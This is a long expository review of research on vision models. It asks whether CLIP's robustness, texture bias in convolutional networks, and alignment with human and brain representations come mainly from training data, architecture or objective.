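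This shows that robustness doesn't require hundreds of millions of images or a language objective, at least for 100 classes. But 2.4 million images is about 24,000 per class, against roughly 1,300 in ImageNet, and JANuS draws partly on LAION and YFCC. The network was trained on varied web images of the test classes, while CLIP's 400 million images covered many other things too. Feuer and colleagues also found that architecture, model size and image resolution can affect robustness substantially. However, they measured robustness by average accuracy on the shifted sets, which rises with anything that makes a model better overall.

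### Which web images help

"Training distribution" is a broad answer, and "diversity", the usual explanation, isn't much more specific. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained separate CLIP models on each of six datasets: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (images from miscellaneous web pages), RedCaps (from the forum site Reddit), Shutterstock (stock images) and WIT (from Wikipedia).

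None of the six sources was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while on ImageNetV2 all six followed the same line. This pattern fits the idea that each source helps with the kinds of images it contains. Stock-image sites sell many illustrations, and Reddit users often photograph their own belongings at home, which is roughly what ObjectNet shows.

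Combining data sources did not make models more robust than using the best single source. When models were trained on 7.5 million images from each of YFCC and LAION, their line fell between the lines for models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave much the same line as the smaller mixture, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models also gave results on the mixture's line. At this scale, then, mixing sources dilutes the benefit of the better one, so robustness must depend on something more specific than diversity.

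### Near-copies, objects and styles

LAION is so large that it might contain the test images, or pictures very like them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, correctly classifying about 35% of those with no close counterpart and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

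They then removed this advantage by deleting every LAION image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did. This took out 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and they trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14%. Near-copies therefore accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's advantage on sketches, and about 30 points remained.

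The deletion removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but it left many other sketches in the training data. The researchers acknowledged that CLIP could have learned what sketches are like from those and what dogs look like from photographs.

A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed all renditions from the training data. The team labelled thousands of images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort a deduplicated LAION of about 200 million images. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of it, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. They still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned data from the 2023 experiment, or more than ten million images.

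They then trained CLIP models on equally large datasets of about 57 million images, with and without renditions. These are the average accuracies on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style:

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

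Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, and putting them back restored it while barely reducing accuracy on photographs. The relative drop on renditions was about the same for datasets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs wouldn't obviously close the gap. If anything, the experiment understates the effect, because the sorting was about 98% precise on the validation images, and roughly one "photograph" in fifty may have been something else.

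On the shifts that involve only photographs (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A), the photograph-only models were as robust as those trained on ordinary LAION, so exposure to drawings can't explain that part of CLIP's robustness. Web photographs must differ from ImageNet's in some helpful way, perhaps in viewpoint or background, but this experiment doesn't identify it.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated style from object more finely. They trained CLIP models on photographs plus controlled sets of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraws" (crude doodles), keeping the dataset sizes comparable. They always tested on the same classes of sketches:

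| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and all other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that aren't possible answers in the test | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles alone closed 11 points of the 25-point gap between the first row and the last, and adding sketches of unrelated objects closed another 7. The remaining 7 required sketches of the right objects. So CLIP can generalise to a style it hasn't seen if it has seen somewhat similar ones, and it can combine a familiar style with a familiar object, but it does better on combinations that were in its training data.

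When the training data contained sketches of only some classes, accuracy on the remaining classes was 28.1%, lower than with no sketches at all. A likely reason is that the model learns to associate sketches with the classes it has seen sketched.

These results explain why the 2023 and 2024 experiments seemed to disagree. CLIP needs examples of the style or of related styles, but not close matches to the test sketches, so deleting those matches lowered its accuracy only slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude in their second paper that web-scale training gives only an illusion of generalisation. That is true of more than half of the accuracy on renditions, but it is too strong as a general claim. Kempf and colleagues' models became more accurate on sketches without training on any, and in the 2024 experiments, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach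 a given accuracy on them.

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of images. More varied styles helped the classifiers too, but CLIP still did better. Fang and colleagues had found no advantage for captions over labels, and Feuer and colleagues had found that labels worked better in their larger training sets. The effect of language therefore seems to depend on the captions, the classes and the amount of data, and there is no sign that it could explain most of CLIP's robustness.

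### Choosing the reference test

Effective robustness is measured with ImageNet as the reference test, which favours models trained on other data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed this by building a second reference test from YFCC images. Models trained on YFCC looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the reference, but models trained on ImageNet looked more robust when the YFCC test was used instead.

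They proposed predicting accuracy on the shifted set from both reference accuracies, x and y, at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b.

By this measure, the average effective robustness of models trained on LAION fell from 5.96 points to zero, and that of models trained on YFCC fell from 2.59 to 0.77. ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy among ImageNet and LAION models, while the two accuracies together explained 98%.

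Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models aren't more robust than standard classifiers. That follows from their definition of robustness, but CLIP is still accurate on sketches. Using LAION as a reference is also a problem, because a test set drawn from it presumably contains drawings too. A model's score on that test set therefore already reflects how well it handles drawings, and adjusting for the score removes part of the effect to be explained. The result fits the coverage account well, since CLIP does about as well on renditions as you would expect from its performance on data like its training data.

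### Distortions that are rare on the web

Test images that are new to a web-trained model have become hard to find. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and similar defects to ImageNet photographs, but LAION, a dataset of web images, is already full of blurred and noisy pictures. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues designed six stranger distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The researchers tested 58 vision models, the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people in a laboratory.

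Most models did much worse than they did on ImageNet-C, but the best ones matched or beat the best human observers. Training on the same distortions can't easily explain that, so some of the robustness of recent models looks like generalisation. It's less clear how much of it comes from their training data, because the models differed in architecture and size, and many had been fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet after pretraining on web images. The scores of nine models pretrained on the same two-billion-pair version of LAION had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older benchmarks. Some of this spread may reflect differences between mild and severe distortions, but it suggests that pretraining data isn't the only influence.

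Training a model to withstand one kind of disturbance doesn't necessarily help with another. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with a version fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to fool a model. The fine-tuned version did worse in most tests with naturally occurring variation.

### From accuracy to representations

Nearly all of these experiments measured accuracy, so Fang and colleagues' claim that diverse data leads to more robust representations is an inference. A zero-shot classifier can fail on a sketch of a dog because the image encoder doesn't recognise the dog, or because it places sketched dogs together but too far from the text vector for "a photo of a dog". Accuracy is low in both cases, but in the second the representation contains the necessary information, and a linear probe trained on sketches could extract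 it.

Crabbé and colleagues examined the representations of 39 models. In most of the robust CLIP models, a few units in the last layer of the image encoder had activations far larger than the rest. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised activations, which is about 3 for a bell-shaped distribution. Kurtosis was well above 3 in most of the robust models and close to 3 in all the non-robust ones, including the CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

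These outliers are probably a by-product of training on large, varied datasets rather than the cause of robustness. CLIP models lost the outliers when fine-tuned on ImageNet but kept some of their robustness.

Crabbé and colleagues also counted how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as objects, colours and textures, each model encoded in some direction of its last layer. Robust CLIP models encoded more concepts than models trained on labels, but so did some non-robust models trained on ImageNet-Captions. The number seemed to depend on the text used in training. Captions can therefore enrich a model's representation even if, as Fang and colleagues found, they don't make the model more robust.

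Kempf and colleagues found that the final layer could be misleading. Their models correctly classified about half of the quickdraws from classes they had seen in that style, but under 2% of those from other classes. The final vectors for quickdraws formed a separate cluster, apparently because half of the training captions named the style. Training with captions that didn't mention style removed this separation in the final layer, but accuracy on classes not seen as quickdraws was still only 0.7%. In the intermediate layers, quickdraws were still less similar to the other styles, as measured by CKA, than the other styles were to one another, and they shared fewer of the most important units with the other styles. The model had apparently learned a partly separate way of processing quickdraws, which couldn't use what the model had learned about objects from photographs.

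## Is texture bias caused by convolution or by the training images?

Ordinary ImageNet models are poor at recognising sketches, which show an object's outline but not its fur, skin or paint. This may be because the models identify objects mainly by surface pattern. Convolution could cause this bias, since each filter covers only a small patch of the image. The training photographs could also cause it, if surface pattern is usually enough to identify the objects in them.

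### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested convolutional networks (CNNs) and people on pictures without texture. The networks recognised black silhouettes much less often than people did, and the gap was wider for line drawings. But the networks might have failed only because these pictures look so unlike photographs. A fairer test needed pictures with natural-looking surfaces, in which the shape came from one kind of object and the texture from another.

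The researchers made such pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. In the best-known example, elephant skin fills the outline of a cat. A standard ResNet-50 classified the original cat photograph as a tabby cat with 71% probability. It classified the combined picture as an Indian elephant with 64% probability, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

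The full test had 1,280 images from 16 categories, such as bears, bottles and clocks. A bottle has no surface pattern of its own, so for "bottle texture" the researchers used a picture crowded with bottles. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape rather than its texture, excluding answers that match neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while all four networks were below 50%: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People told to ignore shape and report texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

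### Repainting ImageNet

To test whether the training images caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet image in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The objects mostly kept their shapes, but their surface patterns no longer indicated the class. After training on these images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, with no change to its architecture.

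A control experiment suggests why ordinary ImageNet training produces so little shape bias. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image, without the spatial relations between distant patches. With patches just 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. On Stylized-ImageNet, the BagNet scored 10.0% and the ResNet-50 79.0%. A network can therefore reach most of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet using only small patches, so there is little pressure to learn larger shapes.

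The retrained network started from ImageNet weights, which gave better results than random ones, so this wasn't a clean comparison of two datasets. It still shows that ResNet-50 can classify mainly by shape, and that changing the training images is enough to make it do so. It is weaker evidence that something specific to ImageNet causes texture bias. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, had a similar bias. Photographs in general may lead networks to rely on texture, or convolutional networks may use texture whenever the images allow it.

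More shape bias didn't guarantee robustness either. On ImageNet-C, which tests networks on images with blur, noise and similar defects, the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had an average error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the 76.7 of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet. Training on both datasets lowered the score to 69.3.

### Augmentation, objective and architecture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made up of small letters, like those of Hermann and Lampinen. The label was either the large letter (shape) or the small one (texture). Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less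 training. Convolution is evidently not a major obstacle to learning shape when the labels require it.

They then varied one part of ImageNet training at a time and measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images. Several changes involved augmentation, which randomly alters the training images each time the network receives them. The results below are for ResNet-50 and close variants, and the starting values differ slightly because the training set-ups differed.

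| Part of training | Change | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Random crops replaced by centre crops | 19.5% → 28.4% |
| Augmentation | Random noise added | 19.5% → 30.7% |
| Augmentation | Noise, blur, colour distortion and larger crops, all applied often | 19.5% → 55.2% |
| Objective | Labels replaced by predicting how far an image has been rotated | 21.9% → 32.3% |
| Objective | Labels replaced by SimCLR | 21.9% → 37.0% |
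| Augmentation | Labels kept, with SimCLR's augmentation and training length | 21.9% → 40.4% |
| Architecture | Convolution replaced by attention | 23.2% → 20.2% |

Cropping matters because standard training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8% of the picture. A crop that small may show plenty of a dog's fur but only part of its body, which makes shape a less reliable guide to the label.

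The greater shape bias of SimCLR, a self-supervised method, is more likely due to its heavy augmentation than to its objective. An ordinary classifier trained with the same augmentation had even more shape bias.

The most direct evidence about convolution comes from replacing every convolution with attention, the mechanism transformers use, which weights nearby positions by their content instead of applying a fixed filter everywhere. This hardly changed the bias. Other architectural differences had larger effects. With the usual random crops, AlexNet had a shape bias of 28.2% and VGG-16 one of 11.2%, a gap of 17 points, more than any single augmentation added to ResNet-50. CORnet models, designed to resemble the primate visual system, ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. Their results support this for combined augmentations,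 but not for each change separately.

Augmentation also lowered ImageNet accuracy, from 76.6% to 72.0% for the model with a shape bias of 55.2%. That model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 22.4% to 30.4%, so it gained effective robustness on sketches.

These figures all describe classifications, so Hermann and colleagues also used the cue-conflict images to train linear probes on the last convolutional layers of networks with a texture bias. The probes on ResNet-50 identified texture 80.9% of the time and shape 66.2% of the time, where chance was 6.25%. The probes on AlexNet identified shape more often than texture, 77.9% against 65.6%. In both networks, shape was harder to decode from later layers. The last convolutional layers therefore contained much of the information about shape, and the later layers discarded or did not use part of it.

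### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. The cue-conflict test measures which cue wins when two compete. A cue may win because it is more conspicuous, even if the network depends more on the other cue in ordinary photographs. They also have three objections to the materials:

- The transferred texture brings colour and pieces of outline with it, so it isn't only texture.
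- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture cue more of the picture than the shape cue.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports the objection about backgrounds. When they put the texture only inside a silhouette and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker.

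Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid to break up the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid to break up local shape, such as a wheel or an ear. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour they converted the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images in 16 categories, with the people choosing from written names. These are the shares of their original accuracy that they kept:

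| | Outline broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |

On this evidence, a standard ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture. A better training recipe raised the same network from 28% to 62%, about the same as a transformer, so the architecture doesn't fix this dependence.

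The comparison between cues is less secure than the comparison between networks, because the manipulations weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained in the images, on scales where an unaltered image scores 1. Smoothing left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left a shape score of only 0.18. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but shuffling clearly removed much more shape than smoothing removed texture, so we would expect shuffling to reduce accuracy more.

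Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares. As a control, the researchers drew only those edges on otherwise intact images. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the edges alone and 7% with the squares shuffled, so the edges could account for up to half of the drop in score, although they also interrupt some real contours. The researchers also counted a network's answer only if its probability was above 0.5. Accepting the top answer at any probability raises the 28% to 36%.

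The choice of categories matters too, because telling a dog from a truck requires less detail than telling two dog breeds apart. When Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape broken up. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of classes, but texture had a larger effect than it had with 16 categories.

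Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" and "shape" mean. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with the shape of the whole object, whereas a 6 × 6 grid destroys features larger than about 37 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Both sets of results would fit a network that identifies a cat from an eye and a patch of fur, wherever they appear, since such a network depends on local shape and hardly at all on the outline.

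In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) also studied ordinary photographs but reached the opposite conclusion. They reported that accuracy differed by up to 66% depending on whether a photograph contained the texture that a network associated with its class. They also found a mismatched texture in over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, the set of pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. But they identified each photograph's texture by finding the texture images for which the network's predictions were most similar. A photograph that the network mistakes for a honeycomb will therefore tend to count as having a honeycomb-like texture, even if something else caused the mistake. Human judges agreed with these texture labels 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The association is probably real, but the reported figures are hard to trust.

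### The same network on photographs, medical images and satellite images

In a further experiment, Burgert and colleagues kept the architecture and the augmentation fixed and changed the subject matter. They trained ResNet-50 on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images, then weakened each cue in the matching test images. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and the unaltered images scored 1:

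relative accuracy = (A_weakened − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

With ten equally common classes, for example, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

Networks trained on everyday photographs lost the most performance when local shape was broken up, and little when texture or colour was removed. Medical networks depended more on colour, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions, except for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Satellite networks depended the most on texture, and noticeably on colour too. Fields and residential areas look much like repeating patterns from above, so they have no typical outline.

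This is strong evidence against the idea that convolution forces a network to rely on one cue. But it doesn't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the labels, because sorting cells by type is a different task from naming animals. The datasets also differed in size, and the training runs differed in length. And each network was tested on the kind of images it was trained on, so the results partly show which cue a task requires. If texture distinguishes a wheat field from a meadow, any accurate classifier will do worse without it.

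When shape was disrupted, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on satellite images lost up to 7% more accuracy than networks trained on satellite images from scratch. When texture or colour was removed, they lost up to 20% less. Both groups were trained on the same satellite images, so the difference came from pretraining.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shape, texture and colour overlap, so no filter can isolate one of them completely. They also point out that some augmentations resemble their manipulations. CutMix, which is common in modern training recipes, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and this may prepare networks for images with shuffled squares. The improvement from 28% to 62% could therefore partly reflect familiarity with broken-up pictures.

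### A revised test

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in the original cue-conflict images. Participants' agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people can't agree on what the texture is, a network's failure to identify it is weak evidence of bias.

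The researchers also object to the formula for shape bias, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, training ResNet-50 to predict rotations raised shape bias by 10 points, mostly because the network classified fewer images by texture. That share fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while the share it classified by shape rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

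Limiting the possible answers also changes the measured shape bias. When convolutional networks could choose from all ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. When they could choose only from the test's own categories, they identified the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. By these averages, the restriction alone raises shape bias from 16% to 40%.

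Kim and colleagues therefore built a new test, REFINED-BIAS, with separate pictures for shape and texture. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten that they recognise mainly by texture (such as brain coral). A network's score on each picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct class, so it scores 1 for ranking that class first and 1/2 for ranking it second. The test averages these scores separately for shape and texture, so a network can do well or badly on both.

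On the new test, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a texture preference (the texture score divided by the sum of the texture and shape scores) of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. A score of 0.49 is almost evenly balanced between shape and texture, but it depends on how recognisable the chosen shapes and textures are. Across the convolutional networks tested, the top answer was correct for 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes, so the new test doesn't show that texture is unimportant.

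Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in how they were trained. On their own test, four groups of methods that should encourage the use of shape, including contrastive learning and mixing images together, all shifted the preference towards shape. Two of these groups showed no significant shift on the cue-conflict images. It is encouraging that the new test's results matched expectations, but this doesn't prove that the test is right, and some groups contained only three models.

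### Raising shape bias through the architecture

Changing a network's architecture can test whether the training data alone determines its texture bias. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, changed only the pooling layers of a trained network, ResNeXt-50. A max-pooling layer shrinks an image's representation by keeping the largest value in each small window. The change spaces the sampled points further apart, so each value depends on a wider area of the image, and it adds no weights. The researchers froze all the convolutional filters and retrained only the final classification layer on six small datasets.

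Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes. It fell by 0.9 on sketches, 1.6 on cartoon faces, 3.7 on textures and 12.8 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift from texture to shape, but they didn't measure shape bias directly. One would also expect large losses and small gains from disturbing filters trained to work with the original pooling.

Another network in their comparison is better evidence, because it had wider-spaced convolutions from the start of its ImageNet training. It beat the standard version by 3.1 points on sketches and 4.3 on cartoon faces, but lost by 26.5 on dog breeds. Architecture can apparently change which cues a network learns from ImageNet, but with much worse performance where fine surface detail matters.

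Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, goes much further and argues that ordinary convolutional networks will stay biased towards texture however much data or augmentation they receive. The accompanying paper, *Position*, compares cue conflict with cue suppression on simple, controlled images. When texture and global shape conflicted, standard networks consistently followed texture, and their apparent shape bias usually came from local fragments of contour.

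That warning about the word "shape" is fair and fits the results with shuffled squares. It doesn't establish that architecture is the root cause, since training on Stylized-ImageNet turned a texture bias into a shape bias without changing the architecture. Local fragments can't easily explain that result. Even a BagNet with patches 33 pixels wide reached only 48.9% on Stylized-ImageNet, 30 points below the full ResNet-50, so the full network must have combined information over longer distances. It is still unclear whether it represented the object's overall form or just several parts in roughly the right places.

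### Image content, augmentation and training recipe

The claim that texture bias comes from data can mean several things, and the evidence is better for some of them than for others.

There is strong evidence that the content of the training images affects texture bias when the change is drastic, as with repainted photographs or satellite pictures. There is only weak evidence that the choice between two ordinary photograph collections matters, because ImageNet and Open Images produced similar biases. Recordings of what infants see would be a more natural test of whether different everyday images favour shape.

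Augmentation has a large effect on texture bias even when the original photographs stay the same. The network learns from the altered images, so augmentation is part of the training distribution. But the people who train the network choose how to augment the images, so a texture bias that depends on tight random crops can't be attributed to the photographs alone.

Augmentation is only one part of a training recipe. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, training three times as long with the same augmentations raised shape bias from 55.2% to 62.2%, so longer training alone may contribute. The modern ResNet-50 recipe that Burgert and colleagues tested ran for 600 passes through ImageNet instead of 100, and also used a different optimiser and loss function. Its effect shows that dependence on local shape isn't built into the architecture, but doesn't show that the data removed it. Modern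 recipes also don't always remove this dependence. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was broken up, despite strong augmentation and pretraining on 300 million additional images.

Convolution therefore doesn't force a network to classify by texture. Changing the training images, including by cropping and distorting them, can reverse the bias, although architecture still affects how strong the bias is under a given kind of training. No one has proven the stronger claim that data determines whether a network represents an object's overall shape, because the usual tests don't reliably distinguish overall shape from a collection of parts.

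## When architecture, objective and data are varied separately, which matters most in vision?

Texture bias is only one property of a representation, and a factor that hardly affects it could still change other properties a lot. To compare architecture, objective and data more broadly, researchers measure how closely whole representations match people's judgments of which objects are alike, brain recordings, or the representations of other networks. The ranking of the three factors depends on which of these comparisons is used.

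### Human similarity judgments

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In an online experiment, 5,301 people chose the odd one out from sets of three of these pictures, giving 1.46 million answers. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared these answers with the representations of a wide range of vision models. For each set, they computed the cosine similarity between the model's representations of each pair of pictures, treated the pair with the highest value as the most alike, and counted the remaining picture as the model's choice. Random choices would match people's a third of the time. Because people disagree with one another, the highest possible match rate is about 67%.

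Architecture made almost no difference. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, two convolutional networks trained with the same objective on the same ImageNet photographs, scored 50.4% and 51.7%, although NASNet-L is 7 points more accurate on ImageNet. Wider or deeper versions of a network weren't consistently better either. Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.10.

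The objective mattered more. Among self-supervised ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, scores ranged from 39.6% to 47.9%. The lowest was for Jigsaw, which learns to reassemble the shuffled pieces of a picture, and the highest was for MoCo-v2, which learns to tell crops of one photograph from crops of others. Supervised ResNet-50s trained with different loss functions also differed substantially.

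The effect of the training data depended on an extra step. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation W to some of the human answers, so that it could stretch the directions people care about and shrink the rest. With S_ab as the dot product of the transformed vectors Wx_a and Wx_b, the fitted probability that people find a and b the most alike of three pictures a, b and c is

exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)).

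They then tested the transformation on objects that had played no part in the fitting. These are some of the scores before and after it:

| Network | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet with labels | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| NASNet-L | ImageNet with labels | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-50 (Jigsaw) | ImageNet without labels | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | ImageNet without labels | 47.3% | 56.4% |
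| CLIP's large transformer | 400 million captioned web images | 46.7% | 60.6% |

Before the transformation, CLIP agreed with people less often than AlexNet, a much older and weaker network. Afterwards, it agreed with them much more often than any ImageNet network in the table did. CLIP's representation evidently contains more of the information people use to judge similarity, but other features account for more of the distance between its vectors. The transformation also slightly narrowed the gaps between objectives, from a range of about 8 points to 6 among the self-supervised ResNet-50s.

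The models trained on image-text pairs all scored about 60% to 61.5% after the transformation, even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Architecture also made little difference, since CLIP's ResNet-50 scored within a point of its large transformer. A very large transformer trained without captions on JFT-3B, Google's private collection of three billion labelled images, scored in the same range. This suggests that the advantage comes from the images or their labels rather than the image-text objective, but the comparison isn't controlled because JFT-3B differs from ImageNet in size, in content and in its list of about 30,000 classes.

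A closer match is EcoSet, a set of photographs whose makers chose its 565 categories to reflect the objects that matter to people. After the transformation, an AlexNet trained on EcoSet agreed with people 51.3% of the time, 2.5 points less than one trained on ImageNet. So the choice between two ordinary photograph collections had a modest effect, opposite to the one EcoSet's makers intended.

The average also hides differences between concepts. Image-text models did much better than the others on trios where the similarity came from a sporting theme. Before the transformation, they were among the worst on vehicles, where ResNets trained with a variant of the usual classification loss did best. ImageNet models were the worst on one group of animals, even though ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds. Training a network to separate the breeds may push apart animals that people would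 group together.

### How a brain-prediction score works

Brain-prediction scores also involve a fitted linear transformation. People look at pictures in a scanner that measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Let X hold a network's activations for the same pictures, with a row for each picture, and let Y hold the voxels' responses. Researchers find the weights W that minimise

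‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights to keep the regression from fitting noise. Researchers then use W to predict the responses to pictures left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, often averaged over voxels. Studies that record from monkey neurons use much the same method.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers can estimate the highest achievable score, called the noise ceiling, by dividing the participants into two groups and measuring how well one group's responses match the other's. Only some researchers divide their scores by this ceiling, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.

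An untrained network can also score above zero, because its random filters respond differently to different pictures and the regression can give more weight to the useful ones. Raugel and colleagues report that their largest network, a self-supervised transformer with seven billion parameters, scored an average of 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards, so training accounted for about two-thirds of the final score.

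### One network on six sets of images

Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, tested whether the training images affect how well a network predicts brain responses. They used a version of AlexNet with a self-supervised objective. Training moves the vectors of five altered crops of each image towards their average and away from the vectors of the 4,096 most recent images.

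They first compared this objective with training on labels, using the same architecture and ImageNet photographs. The network trained on labels was much better at classification but no better at predicting brain responses. Newer self-supervised methods and stronger architectures didn't improve the predictions either.

Konkle and Alvarez then trained the self-supervised network separately on ImageNet, Open Images (another collection of object photographs), scenes, faces, and two mixtures of objects, scenes and faces. One mixture had as many images per training pass as ImageNet, and the other had nearly three times as many. The brain data came from seven people who saw eight items in five orientations and ten people who saw 72 inanimate objects. They used the fitted weights to predict how much a brain region's responses to each pair of pictures would differ, and correlated these predictions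 with the measured differences.

The average difference from the ImageNet network was under 0.044 in correlation. Only the network trained on faces stood out, with its score on the rotated items falling by as much as 0.20 in the object-responsive regions beyond the early visual areas. On the inanimate objects, its score fell slightly in one region and did not fall significantly in the most advanced one, even though it had trained only on faces. The researchers had also lowered its learning rate to keep training stable, so the images weren't the only difference.

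Konkle and Alvarez conclude that most natural images contain the relationships needed to predict these brain responses. Their results fit that conclusion, but the test may have been too easy in some brain regions and too hard in others to reveal differences between training sets. Untrained networks did about as well as trained ones in the early visual areas, so the choice of training images could make little difference there. In the most advanced region, the ImageNet networks captured only about a third of the explainable variation among the 72 objects. All the networks seem to have missed the same structure, and comparing training sets can't show what each contributes to structure that no network captures.

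### Size, training and image type in one family

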